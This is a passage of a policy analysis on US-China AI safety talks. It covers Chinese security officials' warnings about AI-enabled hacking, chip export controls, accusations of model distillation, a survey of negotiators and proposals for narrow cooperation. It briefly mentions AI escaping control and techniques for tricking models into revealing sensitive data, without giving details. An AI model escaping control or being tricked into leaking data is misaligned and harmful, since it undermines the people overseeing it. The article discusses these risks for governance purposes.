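Chinese officials wanted these talks. They repeatedly told their American counterparts that AI mattered, and people briefed on the planning told Reuters that Beijing saw the dialogue as a major result of the September summit. But China has also publicly called for something broader than a warning line between two countries. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the new mechanism was closer to the American approach, a narrow focus on safety and alerts, than to China's preference for broad multilateral rules. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, and did not say that China had changed its position.

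The most revealing Chinese text came from Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, the agency that American prosecutors have accused of hacking companies in at least a dozen countries. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an essay that Chen published in the internet regulator's journal in mid-September, days before the New York talks. Chen cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex break-ins automatically, which seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

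American officials say much the same about Chinese hackers, and the fear may well be sincere, but it also gives Chen's ministry a reason to want such models for itself. The essay doesn't mention China's own hacking, even though the ministry would have to obey any limit the two governments agreed on.

Chen's priorities are also awkward for the notification system. The essay lists six major risks, starting with the threat to political and ideological security, which includes the use of AI to spread rumours. Washington is thinking of rogue agents and attacks on banks. If the governments never define an "AI incident", China could ask the United States to act on an American model that writes political satire.

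Chinese scholars who favour cooperation mostly want it to be narrow, as in Sun's crisis procedures. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the May summit for moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". These scholars don't think the rivalry has eased. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said after Shenzhen that Washington apparently wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks on the same day support that reading.

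### Chips, copying and the suspicion of a trap

Washington kept chips out of the New York talks and went on tightening its controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. Ten days earlier, on a call with Bessent, Chinese officials had expressed "solemn concern" about American economic restrictions, according to Xinhua.

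In June the United States briefly stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, then restored access a few weeks later, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a Chinese-language report on Bessent's November speech. China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which its ministries say would reduce the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly. When both governments defend export controls as protection against danger, each finds it harder to tell whether the other's next safety proposal is really about safety.

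A further obstacle is that American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation on an industrial scale. In June Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help make Kimi K3. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent and He still met 12 days later, but the dispute would make it difficult for laboratories to share information, since Washington has accused several of the Chinese participants of theft.

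Each side suspects that the other wants a deal in order to win the AI race. Sullivan said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They have some grounds for this, since Dario Amodei, when he called in September for slower development, also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Remler warned that Beijing often says it is behind and then gets easier terms, as American officials now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with Obama over hacking.

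### What thirteen negotiators thought possible

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 people who had taken part in such talks and published the results in ChinaTalk before the September summit. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six take part in unofficial talks on AI safety. They gave each of 12 possible topics for an official dialogue two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance of meaningful progress and one for how much the topic matters to reducing serious risks.

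The former officials and the unofficial negotiators both thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance, both by a small margin. The first was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement. The second, using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, is the only one that concerns hacking. The unofficial negotiators were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

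The ratings are useful as a record of the participants' experience but weak as measurement. Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals, and all the former officials were American. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.14, which might push a topic past the halfway point. The difference between the groups is more believable because it holds for almost every topic. People who had tried to negotiate agreements with Beijing expected less than those who had joined talks that didn't require agreement.

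The open-source idea deserves more attention than the official talks have given it. Banks, ministries and armies in both countries run the same open-source software. When its maintainers repair a flaw, both countries' spies can no longer use it against anyone who installs the patch. The two governments could therefore make state hacking harder without promising to do less of it or inspecting each other. Kimmel warns that this would require close cooperation, and each government could still keep its most useful discoveries to itself. But the repairs would be public, so anyone could see whether they were happening.

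### Talk now, wait, or stay away

Singer wants talks now because China will soon have models as dangerous as Mythos and has started to take extreme risks seriously. Singer would keep the agenda narrow, beginning with how to test models, and have each side hold back details such as how it tricks a model into revealing sensitive data. Singer would reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. Kimmel also favours starting small, with information-sharing that later grows into real cooperation. These arguments are strong for accidents and criminals, where both governments gain, but they give very little reason to expect progress on state hacking.

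China Books Review's *Before parity*, written before the May summit, argues that serious talks about control won't be possible until China has comparable models, much as the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons once it had them. Kimmel similarly observes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity before it will negotiate limits. *Before parity* proposes that, in the meantime, the United States use its temporary lead to set principles that would bind both sides, including the most direct limits on state hacking in this debate. Both countries would refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure. When a new model clearly surpassed the others, its owner would observe a pause so that defenders could catch up, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Chinese companies that matter to the whole economy could have Anthropic's engineers test their code with Mythos.

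Giving the other side's defenders time is a real concession, and outsiders could partly verify it because release dates are public. But nobody could check what the intelligence agencies did with the model during the pause. Waiting also has a drawback if the laboratories keep improving, because the rival will have more to give up when it finally agrees to negotiate.

Some American policymakers oppose talks altogether, arguing that if the first country to build a much more capable AI wins everything, slowing down to negotiate could be disastrous. Critics also say that China concedes little and uses long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. The Geneva talks and the short life of the 2015 agreement support that criticism. The evidence is mixed on whether talks keep the United States from acting against China. The administration shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade deal,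 but it accused six Chinese firms just before one round of AI talks and restricted chips just before the next summit. As long as Washington is willing to take such steps while talking, it loses little by holding a narrow dialogue. The United States has not offered to limit its own spying either, so the critics can't show that a better offer would have failed.

### A wider compact

Other countries run the same software as the US and China but are not part of their talks. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, the Prime Minister's Office announced. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would go further than anything the US and China have announced,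 and Britain's AISI has already tested models from both countries.

The proposal already faces opposition. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. China prefers to work through the UN, and at a G20 meeting in North Carolina before the September talks, it signed US-promoted principles that discourage new AI-specific rules. Burnham's central demand, human control, is easier to accept, since Xi uses nearly the same words. But a spy agency could probably meet that demand and keep hacking, as long as its officers stayed in charge of their AI agents.
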